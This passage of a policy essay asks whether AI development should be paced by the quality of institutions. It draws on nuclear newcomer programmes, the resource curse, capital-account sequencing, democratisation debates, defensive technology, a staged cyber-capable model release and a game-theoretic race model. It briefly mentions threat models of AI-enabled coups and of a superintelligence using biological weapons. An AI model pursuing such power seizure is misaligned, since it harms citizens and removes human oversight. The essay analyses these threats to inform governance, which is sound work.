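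Delay is most useful for reforms that people can win now but may not be able to win later. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the bargaining power of workers and taxpayers will shrink as AI replaces them. *Position* recommends taxing AI before governments lose the incentive to do so. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) adds that very rapid change could happen faster than institutions can adapt and erode trust in democracy. Slower automation would give people more time to use their bargaining power to settle who will own AI, who will pay tax on it and what everyone else will receive. This is the best institutional argument for delay, and it applies even if existing AI is already doing some harm.

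Limits on surveillance are also easier to set early, because refusing a camera network is simpler than dismantling one. They concern deployment, so a government can adopt them without pausing development. In the invented example at the start, they would reduce the points lost each year to existing AI, which could make a harmful pause useful.

Kulveit and colleagues also want ways to measure how much influence people still have, limits on AI's autonomy in important decisions, and democratic processes that are faster and more representative. Measurement should come early, because it could show voters whether a pause was helping. For example, a government could publish each year how much of its revenue came from taxes on wages and how many of its decisions a person had really made.

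A legislature with a willing majority could pass AI taxes, surveillance limits and reporting rules within one term. Rebuilding a civil service that has lost its experienced staff takes much longer, so a pause of a year or two would not be enough.

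## Has anything else powerful been paced by the quality of institutions?

The idea that a country should wait until its institutions are ready is older than the debate over AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives roughly this advice to countries that want their first nuclear power station, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) gives it to countries opening their markets to foreign capital. Some economists argue that the quality of institutions also determines whether oil and minerals make a country richer or poorer. The idea has a worse reputation when applied to democratization, because it gives dictators an excuse for delay.

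### A first nuclear power station

The IAEA's *Milestones in the Development of a National Infrastructure for Nuclear Power* (2024) divides the work into three phases. In the first, a government studies what nuclear power would commit it to, until it can make an informed decision. If it goes ahead, it spends the second phase writing laws and building a regulator and an operating company, until it is ready to negotiate a contract. In the third, contractors build the plant and the regulator licenses and inspects it, until the operator is ready to run the reactor.

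The country has to deal with the same 19 issues in every phase. Some are physical, such as the electricity grid, the site and radioactive waste, but many are institutional, including nuclear law, trained staff, emergency planning and safeguards (checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons). The requirements get stricter as the programme advances. Before the country negotiates a contract, its regulator should be able to carry out all its licensing and inspection duties, though it may still need help from a foreign regulator that has licensed a similar plant. When the reactor is ready to start, outsiders should be able to see that the regulator is competent and effectively independent. It needs enough authority, staff and money, and freedom from pressure by other departments or changing politics.

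A country can ask the IAEA for a review mission, in which experts assess all 19 issues. The agency then turns the results into the country's work plan, according to its *Milestones Approach*. Experts completed 19 of these missions between the 2015 and 2024 editions of the guide.

A country reaches each milestone when it finishes the work, not on a set date. It usually takes at least 10 to 15 years to get from first considering nuclear power to starting a reactor. The EU, by contrast, set fixed starting dates for its rules on high-risk AI.

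By 2024, two countries that had followed the approach, the United Arab Emirates and Belarus, were running reactors. Bangladesh agreed in February 2011 that Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, would build two reactors at Rooppur. The first supplied electricity to the grid on 17 November 2026, nearly 16 years later (World Nuclear News, *Bangladesh's Rooppur 1 supplies country's first nuclear energy*, 2026). It still has to complete a ten-month trial, and the regulator has to approve the next stage. Haddad had expected Bangladesh to be loading fuel in mid-2025, about a year before it did (*IAEA Support to Member States and the Milestones Approach*). Rosatom is also building Türkiye's first plant, under a 2010 agreement (Hürriyet Daily News, *Akkuyu NPP's Unit 1 launch set for fall 2026*, 2026). In mid-November, the energy minister still hoped to start the plant's first reactor within weeks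 (Hürriyet Daily News, *Türkiye targets initial Akkuyu reactor startup within weeks*).

So the IAEA's estimate of the time needed is realistic, or slightly optimistic. Whether its guidance makes reactors safer is much harder to judge, since there are few newcomers and they haven't been running reactors for long.

Nobody has to follow the guidance. The IAEA's *Infrastructure development* describes starting a nuclear programme as each country's sovereign decision, which the agency does not influence. The guide is expert opinion and does not represent a consensus of the agency's members. Suppliers may use it to judge whether a customer is ready, but they can also ignore it and sell anyway. Rosatom built the plant in Belarus and is building those in Bangladesh, Egypt and Türkiye, so a lot depends on which shortcomings one supplier is willing to overlook in its customers.

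Governments still have good reasons to do most of the work. They want the electricity, and the IAEA warns that neglecting any of the 19 issues can cause expensive delays or even make the project fail. With a contract as large as Rooppur's, which was worth $12.65 billion, a government could lose a lot of money because of a weak regulator.

The approach requires competence in one field but very little general accountability. The IAEA assumes that a country considering nuclear power is politically, economically and socially stable. Belarus connected its first reactor to the grid in November 2020, three months after a disputed presidential election, while police were arresting thousands of protesters. The agency can reasonably leave accountability aside because a reactor doesn't give a ruler much new power over citizens, but nobody could reasonably do so for an AI system that might replace soldiers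 and officials.

The approach also affects only the country that wants the reactor. Engineers elsewhere keep improving reactors while Bangladesh trains inspectors, so the AI equivalent would be a condition on deployment, not on capability development. It can work because a nuclear plant is enormous, takes years to build and comes from one of a handful of suppliers, whereas an AI model with open weights can reach a new country in the time it takes to download.

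### Oil and mineral wealth

Countries rarely wait for good institutions before they extract oil or copper, so their experience is useful evidence of what happens when extraction doesn't depend on the quality of institutions. In *Institutions and the Resource Curse* (2006), Mehlum, Moene and Torvik tried to explain why resources seem to have helped Norway and Botswana but harmed Nigeria and Venezuela.

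In their model, entrepreneurs can either run businesses or specialise in grabbing resource money, for instance through corruption. Let *λ* be the amount of that money each producer gets, divided by the amount each grabber gets. If *λ* is zero, the grabbers take everything. If it is one, grabbing has no advantage. Everyone chooses production as long as *λ* is at least

*λ*\* = *R*/(*R* + *P*)

Here *R* is the income from resources, and *P* is the total profit from production when every entrepreneur is a producer. If *R* and *P* are equal, the threshold is 0.5. If *R* is nine times as large as *P*, the threshold is 0.9.

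Below the threshold, finding more oil makes the country poorer. It draws entrepreneurs out of production, and because each business provides customers for the others, the remaining businesses become less profitable and more entrepreneurs leave. Above the threshold, extra resource income adds to the country's total income.

The formula implies that the larger the prize, the better institutions have to be to stop people from fighting over it. If AI is similar, a fixed standard that institutions must meet before development continues would become too low as systems grew more capable, and a regulator that was good enough for one generation of models might not be good enough for the next.

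To test the theory, Mehlum and colleagues compared the growth of 87 countries between 1965 and 1990. They measured resource wealth by exports of primary products, such as oil, metals and crops, as a share of national income in 1970. They rated institutions from 0 to 1 by averaging five indexes, which covered the rule of law, the quality of the bureaucracy, corruption, and the risks that a government would seize property or break contracts. After allowing for differences in initial income, openness and investment, they estimated the effect of resources on yearly growth as

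−14.34 + 15.40 × institutional quality

The effect is zero at an institutional quality score of 0.93. Only 15 of the 87 countries scored that high, including Norway, Australia, Canada and the United States.

If resource exports are larger by ten percentage points of national income, annual growth is 0.66 points lower in a country that scores 0.5 for institutional quality, a serious loss over 25 years. In a country with a perfect score, annual growth is only 0.11 points higher. The estimate is therefore much stronger evidence that resources do harm under bad institutions than that they help under good ones.

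The threshold also varies a great deal with the method. Mehlum and colleagues calculated only one threshold, 0.93, but they published enough coefficients to work out others. The table shows what a ten-point increase in resources does to yearly growth in four of their regressions.

| Measure of resources and sample | Institutions at the middle of the scale | Institutions at the top | Where the harm ends |
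|---|---|---|---|
| Primary exports, 87 countries | −0.66 points | +0.11 points | 0.93 out of 1 |
| Primary exports, 59 countries outside Africa | −0.54 points | +0.01 points | 0.99 out of 1 |
| Mineral production, 87 countries | −0.30 points | +1.17 points | 0.60 out of 1 |
| Primary exports, 71 countries, institutions rated by rule of law alone | −1.05 points | −0.46 points | Never (8.3 on a scale that stops at 6) |

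In each of these regressions, resources do more harm where institutions are worse. But a government using them to decide when it was safe to start drilling would have got four very different answers. Without the African countries, the difference institutions make is no longer statistically significant at the 5% level, though this may be partly because the sample is smaller.

Other economists have questioned whether there is a resource curse. Brunnschweiler and Bulte pointed out in *The Resource Curse Revisited and Revised* (2006) that resource exports as a share of national income measure a country's dependence on resources, not how much it has. A country whose bad government has driven out every other industry will look rich in resources by this measure and also grow slowly. They found that dependence did not affect growth once they accounted for its causes, while having more resources was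 associated with faster growth and better institutions. If they are right, much of the apparent harm came from bad government rather than resources.

Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2006), in *Cursed by Resources or Institutions?*, discuss a "double resource curse", in which resource money also damages institutions that were already bad. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could have a similar effect. The type of resource may matter as well. Boschini (2012), in *The Resource Curse and its Potential Reversal*, distinguishes between weak institutions and the nature of the resource, both of which can make wealth easy to grab. Diamonds are easier to steal than farmland. A trained AI model is valuable and fits on a few disks, so it is probably more like diamonds, although running many copies takes data centres that are hard to hide.

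Average growth is a poor measure of the dangers that most worry people about AI, since a country can grow quickly under a ruler nobody can remove. A country can also leave its oil in the ground while it reforms, and foreign companies can't normally extract it without permission. A country that postpones building a powerful AI system has no such protection against rivals who build one first.

### Opening to foreign capital

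In September 1997, the IMF's management tried to make the free movement of capital one of the Fund's official goals, as Madhyam's *Deciphering the Review of the IMF’s Institutional View on Capital Flows* recounts. The Asian financial crisis had begun that summer. South Korea, for example, had let its banks take out large short-term foreign loans before it supervised them adequately, and lenders suddenly refused to renew the loans. The IMF dropped the proposal in 1998. It stopped favouring a "big bang" opening and began to stress the pace and order in which countries open to capital flows.

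Economists had trouble finding a clear overall effect of financial openness on growth. In *Thresholds in the Process of International Financial Integration* (2009), Kose, Prasad and Taylor estimated how the relationship between openness and growth varied with country characteristics such as institutional quality and financial depth (the size of a country's financial system relative to its economy). They found thresholds for both, above which the balance between the benefits and risks of openness improved significantly.

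They also found that the thresholds were lower for foreign direct investment and shares than for debt. This makes sense because a foreign company can't pull out a factory in a panic and shareholders bear part of any loss, whereas lenders can demand their money back just when a country is least able to pay. A country with mediocre institutions might therefore be ready for a foreign car factory but not for billions in short-term loans.

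The IMF's official advice, adopted in 2012, follows a similar order. A country would admit direct investment early, then long-term investment in shares and bonds as its laws, accounting standards and bank supervision improved. Short-term flows would come last. The IMF doesn't assume that every country should open completely. When it reviewed the policy, the IMF (2022) kept its advice on liberalisation but added that countries may sometimes restrict inflows before they cause trouble.

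This is the most useful of the three cases for deciding how to deploy AI, because it suggests an order for allowing different uses instead of a single decision to open or wait. A government might let its agencies use AI to translate documents now, to help assess tax returns once it has a proper appeals procedure, and for police surveillance only once courts can supervise it. Some of the more dangerous uses might never be allowed. Kose, Prasad and Taylor had decades of data on capital flows, but nobody has comparable data on advanced AI, so the hard part would be finding out which uses should come early.

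A country that opens too early can also restrict new inflows later, as the 2022 advice allows. The first crisis may do severe damage, but the country can reverse the policy, unlike the release of an AI model's weights.

A country that waits to reach the threshold before opening its financial system could also miss out on help in improving its banks. Foreign banks can bring expertise, and foreign investors may insist on honest accounts.

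### Carothers and the sequencing fallacy

The same problem is central to a debate about democracy. Dozens of countries moved away from authoritarian rule in the last quarter of the twentieth century. But Haggard and Kaufman's *Democratization During the Third Wave* reports that many of the later transitions, perhaps most, ended in regimes that held elections but allowed only limited opposition. The political scientists Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder also argued that democratising states are more likely to get into conflicts than stable autocracies are. Some analysts concluded that a country should establish the rule of law and a working state before it holds competitive elections.

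Thomas Carothers, a specialist in democracy at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called this the sequencing fallacy. In *How Democracies Emerge* (2007), he wrote that sequencing is attractive because it promises to put the unpredictable behaviour of new voters and leaders into "a sturdy cage built of laws and institutions" (quoted in Wilson, 2012). But until elections are held, an autocrat has to build those laws and institutions.

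Autocrats are usually unwilling to build good institutions before holding elections. Independent courts could rule against them, and an impartial civil service would stop them from rewarding their supporters with jobs. Many also lack the ability to build such institutions, and *How Democracies Emerge* adds that outsiders such as the United States have less influence over other countries' choices than advocates of sequencing think. Telling such rulers that elections must wait for good institutions gives them a respectable reason never to hold any elections. Carothers therefore expected sequencing to postpone democracy indefinitely.

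A related objection is that institutions grow through use. An election commission learns to run elections by running them, and a court gains authority when it rules against a government and the government obeys. A country that waits for these bodies to mature without giving them real work may wait a very long time. Where conditions were unfavourable, Carothers preferred to start introducing the main elements of political competition right away, but gradually, rather than rush into full elections.

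Snyder had been a discussant at a Carnegie Endowment (2007) debate on the article that January, and he and Mansfield replied in print later that year. They argued that pushing a country into competitive elections too soon risks war and sectarian violence, and makes a stable democracy harder to establish afterwards. A politician who wins the first election by stirring up fear of a minority then controls the police and the broadcasters, and has a strong incentive to keep the courts weak.

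Neither side's best argument fully refutes the other's. Mansfield and Snyder may be right that early elections are dangerous in weak states, but this doesn't show that another ten years of dictatorship would make elections safer. Even if Carothers is right that few autocrats prepare their countries for democracy, holding elections without that preparation is no less likely to lead to civil war.

### Who gains from waiting?

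AI differs from elections mainly in who wants the delay. An autocrat who must build courts before holding elections benefits if the courts are never finished. AI companies and most governments want stronger systems, so a rule that made them wait for a competent auditor would give them a reason to pay for one. They would be more like a government that must train inspectors to get a nuclear reactor it wants.

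Citizens also lose different things when elections are delayed than when AI is. Elections are the main way people remove bad rulers, so postponing them takes away a check on power. Postponing more capable AI could deprive people of new medicines and higher incomes, but they would keep whatever power they already have over their rulers. They might miss out on some AI tools for scrutinising officials, although existing systems can do some of this.

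Carothers's warning still applies to anyone who gains from waiting. A company with the best model might support standards that its smaller rivals can't meet. A ruler who already has enough AI to watch dissidents might welcome a delay in the next generation, and would have no reason to reform the courts in the meantime. And if a government could decide by itself that the public wasn't ready for a system while its own security services kept using it, the condition would protect that government instead of restraining it.

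His point about learning through use also holds for much of AI deployment, as Washington's late response to AI hacking suggests. Releasing ordinary systems in stages is close to the gradual approach he recommended.

Mansfield and Snyder have the better argument about the most dangerous systems. They worry that whoever wins a premature first election will control the institutions that everyone needs for the second. A small group that used AI to take power could control those institutions more thoroughly than the winner of a bad election, so the courts might never improve with practice. Frontier development is therefore closer to their case than to Carothers's, though most everyday uses of AI are closer to his.

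A conditional pace could take account of both arguments if those who want the stronger system had to carry out the reforms, and if nobody who benefits from a longer wait could decide when it ends. The IAEA's approach meets the first condition fairly well, because a government that wants a reactor has to build the regulator. It does not need to meet the second, because a government that spends billions on a power station rarely wants to keep it switched off.

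## Could protective technology be sped up instead?

Someone who doubts that governments would use a delay to reform themselves might prefer to speed up technologies that make powerful AI less dangerous, such as vaccines and secure software. These help people under both good and bad governments, and anyone can fund them without first stopping others from building AI.

### Changing the order of inventions

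In 2002, Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* that people probably can't prevent the development of a technology with large commercial potential. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single violation of a ban on self-replicating nanobots could be fatal. People have more influence over which technologies come first, so Bostrom proposed delaying dangerous technologies and accelerating beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies.

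His version already depended on institutions. He considered a development neutral for security if it helped attack and defence equally, unless it took place in "countries we identify as responsible". He also listed surveillance among the technologies worth pursuing vigorously, partly because it could make necessary rules easier to enforce. Chinese police have since bought facial recognition in response to local protests, so whether surveillance protects people depends on who runs it.

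In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) define the approach by how technologies affect one another's risks. They look for cases where one technology makes another safer and somebody could change which arrives first. Sandberg, who co-wrote that paper, gives an example in a chapter partly based on it, also titled *Differential Technology Development*. He points out that there was no strong reason for vaccines to come after long sea voyages. If vaccines had come first, they could have prevented the epidemics that European ships brought to the Americas.

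The paper distinguishes risk-increasing technologies from three kinds that reduce risk. The table gives an example of each from Sandberg's chapter and adds a possible AI counterpart.

| Kind of technology | What it does | Example | Possible counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Creates a danger or makes one worse | Research that makes pathogens spread more easily | A model that turns software flaws into attacks |
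| Safety | Changes the risky technology itself | Locks that prevent the use of a nuclear weapon without a code | Training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests |
| Defensive | Reduces the harm without changing the risky technology | Seat belts and airbags | Repairing software before attackers find its flaws |
| Substitute | Provides the same benefit with less risk | Solar power in place of fossil fuels | A system that can design drugs but do little else |

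### When speeding things up works

Sandberg compared past attempts to ban technologies. Bans tend to work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, and when a single body makes and enforces the decision. Frontier AI needs visible facilities, but many people want it and no single body decides.

A protective technology needs only one willing funder. If 20 independent bodies each have a 10% chance of recognising and funding a good project, the chance that at least one funds it is 88%. But restraint fails if even one company releases a dangerous model. If 20 companies each independently have a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that such a model is safe to release, the chance that at least one releases it is also 88%. Sandberg calls this problem the unilateralist's curse. This difference is a strong reason to favour protective technology when institutions are mediocre,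 because one competent agency can do a lot of good even if the others do nothing.

The funder's money also has to make a difference. Solar power shows that it can. The price of a solar module has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total number shipped, but governments and companies had to keep paying for solar power while it was too expensive to compete. Sandberg expects money to help most when a field is neglected or researchers are improving an existing tool. A good protective technology also acts directly on the danger, spreads cheaply and doesn't create a serious danger of its own.

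Someone must also predict the danger early enough. Cryptographers know that a large quantum computer could break most current encryption, so they are developing replacements before such a computer exists. Prediction is easier when the danger follows from a technology's defining feature, as with the energy released by a nuclear bomb, or when the technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly. Prediction is hardest for general-purpose technologies, which have many indirect effects. AI is one of these, so "speed up the good kinds of AI" is poor advice, and better screening of DNA orders is a much clearer target.

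### Protection without a trusted centre

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, worries that whoever organises the protection may become dangerous themselves. In November 2023, he proposed d/acc, short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. It extends Bostrom's idea by favouring tools that don't give more power to a central authority. Buterin (2025) writes in *d/acc* that the technology should keep people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge".

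He also thinks that easy defence is good for democracy. When attack is easier, people are likely to fight until the strongest side rules, or to accept a protector who then never leaves.

Pandemics are the best example in Buterin (2025), *My response to AI 2027*, which answers a scenario where a superintelligence kills almost everyone with biological weapons by 2030. He estimates that cleaner indoor air could reduce the transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of four, rapid testing and quarantine by a factor of three, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would reduce transmission by a factor of 18. Even measles would barely spread, since a person with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others in a population with no immunity.

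These numbers are rough guesses, and the full reduction needs almost everyone to take part. But the approach has a political advantage, because air filters are much less useful to a ruler against dissidents than a network of cameras. Buterin calls this kind of defence "armor the sheep", as opposed to hunting down all the wolves, which would take universal surveillance.

AI safety researchers objected that there might be only a few years left to build protective technology. Buterin found this compelling, and in January 2025 he added two ways of slowing AI down. One is legal liability for harm done with AI, which would fall mainly on users but also on companies that deploy or develop it. He would even consider making the owners of hacked equipment liable, which would give every hospital and data centre a strong reason to improve its security.

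If liability weren't enough, Buterin would build a pause button into industrial AI chips. The chips would stop working unless three major international bodies signed an authorisation every week. This could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. The signatures would cover every device or none, so a government couldn't quietly exempt its own army. That matters to Buterin because he thinks armed forces are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

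The pause button is far more centralised than the rest of d/acc. Since all three bodies have to sign, any one could shut down nearly all large-scale AI by refusing. This protects people well against a body that wants to continue recklessly, but poorly against one that wants to stop everybody for selfish reasons. Liability also depends on institutions, because it requires courts that can make powerful companies pay.

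By July 2025, Buterin was writing that superintelligence would be less risky in ten years than in three, and less risky still in 30. He said his defences would require local authorities to run physical security without all being controlled by the leading AI. They would also require that this AI be unable to hack all the authorities' defences at once, or to control information so completely that nobody tries to resist. He wants AI to spread widely enough that no one gets far ahead, but he does not think making a model open source justifies advancing the frontier faster.

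More recently, Buterin has written about the organisations that build technology, and ForkLog reports his view that any serious project should plan how to prevent power from concentrating within it, just as it plans how to make money. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discusses "sanctuary technology", systems that help people stay safe and coordinate without taking away their freedom. Both ideas make d/acc less of an alternative to good institutions than it first appears, because somebody has to design and defend those limits on power.

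### AI tools for institutions

In a summary of their paper, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues see merit in defining technology broadly enough to include "institution design principles". Under that definition, a better way to audit a ministry could count as a protective technology, and AI might help provide it.

Forecasting is the easiest use to check, because people eventually find out who was right. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if something happens, and the price serves as an estimate of its probability. A regulator could use such a market to estimate how likely a new model is to cause a serious incident within a year, then compare the estimate with the developer's assurances. The market would need to be large, since a developer could afford to move the price in a small one.

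For fact-checking, Buterin likes Community Notes, a system on the social network X that attaches a correction to a post only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. He also mentions Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that looks for scams and rumours on the user's own phone. He hopes people will have AI assistants that run on their own devices, are loyal to them and warn them about manipulation. Such assistants may be harder to train than manipulative AI, because a developer can easily measure whether a message changed someone's mind but not whether it should have.

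AI can also help people negotiate. An online tool called pol.is lets participants vote on one another's statements and identifies those that otherwise opposed groups both support. Google DeepMind researchers tested another tool, the Habermas Machine, and published the results in Science in 2024. Small groups of people in Britain wrote down their opinions on political questions. The AI drafted a statement for the whole group, then revised it after they criticised it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. But the human mediators were other participants, not professionals, and the groups' agreements had no practical consequences.

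Agreements between countries are harder because each side may suspect the other of cheating. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. A government might one day use such proofs to show that its data centres had kept to an agreed limit without disclosing what they were computing. Buterin points out that many technologies for protecting hardware from hackers would also help inspectors verify a treaty on advanced chips, so funding them could make a later slowdown easier.

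Buterin's "deep funding" suggests how a few people might supervise AI that checks officials. It divides money among open-source software projects according to how much each contributed to the others. Jurors compare a small random sample of projects, competing AI models estimate the rest, and the final answer combines the models' estimates in whatever way best fits the jurors' judgements. An audit office could use the same method for government contracts. Inspectors would examine a random sample thoroughly, and the AI models whose results best matched theirs would check the remainder. Officials wouldn't know which contracts a person would read. However, someone would still have to act on what the auditors found, and the tax department in Bullock and colleagues' example failed at that step.

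Buterin gives no figures for how much any of these tools has improved an institution's decisions. The case for them is mostly that they are cheap and that a country can try them without waiting for an agreement with anyone else.

### Giving defenders a head start

In 2026, Anthropic tried giving a dangerous technology to defenders first. It announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and said the model was a leap forward in finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, with up to $100 million in credits for using the model to secure their software. Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

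*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence and combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can exploit flaws. It found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, also found a significant improvement in simulated attacks with many steps. If the rest of the industry had followed the trend, it would have matched Mythos Preview around November. Anthropic therefore used about two of its seven months.

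Defenders found more flaws in that time. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 2.4 times its 2025 level in April and 3.6 times that level in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said the latest models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite human researchers, though the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw.

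It is less clear how much of this was due to the model. Participants were also spending far more on the search, and Epoch AI thinks earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, heavily audited software for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. The startup AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to show what Mythos Preview could do.

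Mythos Preview seems to have been better at judging how serious a flaw was and at avoiding false alarms, which saves experts a lot of time. It could often show that a flaw was real by building a working attack. Anthropic couldn't have removed that dangerous ability without making the model less useful to defenders, so it could only decide who got the model and when.

The head start probably let some important organisations repair their software sooner. Nobody can say how many attacks it prevented, because there is no comparable case in which Anthropic released the model to everyone at once. A count of recorded flaws also doesn't show how many users installed the repairs.

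Anthropic chose who took part. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes the programme as limited to "a few major technology companies". Starting with them was sensible, since an enormous number of people use their software. But a hospital or water company that wanted the model had to rely on Anthropic's judgement. Amazon, whose cloud business took part, is a major investor in Anthropic. There is no evidence that this influenced the choice, but published criteria and an outside body to hear complaints would have made favouritism easier to rule out.

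Project Glasswing also delayed general deployment while defenders worked. Development continued, and by June Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5, which was modestly better at hacking. The arrangement worked because the leading company chose to hold back. A less careful company with the same lead could have sold the earlier model to everybody in April.

### Who decides what counts as protective?

Many technologies help both attackers and defenders. Nielsen quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". Von Neumann overstated this, since seat belts are almost entirely protective, but a tool for finding software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. *Beyond Defensive Technology* asks whether engineers could make technologies that operate only when someone is using them for defence. A flaw-finding tool might check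 that a company owns the system it wants to test, but somebody would have to run the check and stop people from removing it.

Even experts can misjudge which side a technology will help. In the 1960s, the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how surfaces scatter radar waves. Soviet military censors saw no value in the work and let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to help design stealth bombers.

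People who understand a technology may still disagree about whether it protects anyone. In the 1990s, the American government restricted exports of strong encryption because it could help criminals and foreign enemies. Today the same technology protects bank accounts and shields dissidents from the police. If a government alone decides what counts as protective, it will tend to support tools that protect the government, so Buterin has good reason to want many independent funders.

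An organisation can make its own safety technology useless. The United States began fitting coded locks to its nuclear weapons in the 1960s. According to Sandberg, military resentment delayed their proper use for years, and officers may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros. In AI, auditors would have to look for similar problems, such as software safeguards that staff routinely switch off.

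Some dangers may have no good defence. Nielsen gives the example of self-replicating machines that are easy to make and hard to stop. The only protection against them might be never to develop them. In that case, speeding up defences would waste time, and people would need the power to forbid a line of research.

These mistakes usually do less harm than mistakes about the overall pace of AI. If a foundation pays for a vaccine that doesn't work, it loses money and other foundations can fund something else. If an international body wrongly stops all frontier AI, or wrongly allows it to continue, everyone has to live with the result. Differential technology development can therefore work with weaker institutions than a global speed limit would need, provided that no single institution controls the list.

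### How much waiting would still be necessary?

Speeding up protective technology helps if it shortens the time between a danger arriving and protection against it being in place. Suppose a dangerous AI system is three years away, while a defence needs three years of research and then two years to install, leaving people exposed for two years. If AI doubles the speed of research on both sides, the dangerous system arrives in 1.5 years and the defence in 3.5, so people are still exposed for two years. Faster research alone doesn't shorten the exposure, because installing filters or repairing software still takes just as long.

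Buterin would reply that AI can speed up installation too. If the world's strongest AI could cover forests with factories by 2030, he writes, the second-strongest could put sensors and filters in buildings. That is a fair answer to a scenario with such advanced technology, but it is less convincing for the next few years, when landlords have to pay for the filters and hospitals have to take old machines offline to update them. In the example, the gap would close only if installation were faster or the danger came later.

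Supporters of protective technology don't present it as a complete alternative to slowing down. Buterin wants both. The original 2022 version of *Differential technology development* proposed a "principle" and called for delaying risk-increasing technologies as well as advancing protective ones. Sandbrink and colleagues later revised their summary to describe the approach as one lens among others and "not a substitute" for broader governance.

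How far protective technology can replace tying the pace of AI development to institutional quality depends on who poses the threat. Against a terrorist with a pathogen or a criminal gang with a hacking tool, good defences could make a long delay unnecessary. They would work almost as well in a country with weak courts, as long as someone maintained them. They offer much less protection against a head of government who commands the army and the police, because that person can control many of the defences too. Encryption and widely available AI would help citizens somewhat, but the main safeguards against an AI-enabled coup are auditors, legislators and rules about who can command military systems.

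The two approaches combine best in a rule that requires specific protective measures before each step in AI development. Speeding up those measures would then shorten the wait, and AI companies would have a reason to help pay for them. For instance, before a company released a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, the rule could require that operators of hospitals, power grids and water systems had received access to it and had enough time to repair the flaws they found. An outside body would have to confirm this, and it would need to be independent enough to refuse a company that was losing money every week it waited.

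## Would slowing down give power to someone worse?

A law that makes AI companies wait until hospitals have repaired their software applies only in countries that pass it. If companies elsewhere keep going, they may overtake the ones that waited, and the strongest AI may end up with less accountable people. How much this matters depends partly on what those companies would do with their lead, and partly on whether they would have held back too.

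### When racing makes sense

Carlsmith gives an example of two countries that could each build superintelligence. Country A believes that if it races and wins, there is a 50% chance that everyone dies, and otherwise A shapes the world that follows. If country B wins, A puts the chance of extinction at 60%, and otherwise B shapes the world. If both hold back, the risk falls to 10%, and the world that follows is somewhere between what A wants and what B wants.

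Suppose A values extinction at 0, a world shaped by A at 1, and a world shaped by B at *v*. If both hold back, suppose the result is halfway between the two worlds, so A's payoff is 0.9 × (1 + *v*)/2. Carlsmith gives no figures for a race that both sides enter, so suppose each is equally likely to finish first. If A thinks B's world is half as good as its own, *v* is 0.5 and A's payoffs are as follows.

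| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0.675 | 0.20 |
| A races | 0.50 | 0.35 |

If B races, A should race too, because A's victory would be safer than B's and A would prefer it. If B holds back, A should too, because racing alone would add 40 percentage points of extinction risk for a somewhat better world. If B reasons the same way, mutual racing and mutual restraint are both stable.

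If each country would slow down as long as its rival did too, they are in what game theorists call a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would race whatever the other did, even though both would prefer mutual restraint. Carlsmith thinks people are too quick to assume that AI is a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, a country that announces that its rival is bound to race, and races for that reason, can cause the rival to race.

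The result depends heavily on how bad B's rule would be.

| Value of B's world to A (*v*) | Both hold back | A races alone | Both race | How sure A must be that B will hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.675 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 46% |
| 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 84% |
| 0 (as bad as extinction) | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.25 | Certainty is not enough |
| −1 (far worse than extinction) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 | Certainty is not enough |

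Once *v* drops below about 0.11, A should race even if it knows that B will hold back, and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. An enforceable treaty would still help, because A prefers mutual restraint to a race. Below −0.8, A prefers a race to mutual restraint, so A would not want even a perfectly enforced treaty.

*US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned in September 2026 that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. Taken literally, his warning puts *v* near zero or lower. But politicians often talk this way before a summit, and two months later Bessent was arguing for cooperation with China on AI.

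Much also depends on how A views the outcome if both sides hold back. A may hate the prospect of B ruling the world and still be fairly content with each country governing itself. With a 10% risk of extinction, mutual restraint is better for A than racing alone as long as A values that coexistence more than 56% as much as its own victory. Someone can therefore think very badly of the Chinese government and still favour mutual restraint.

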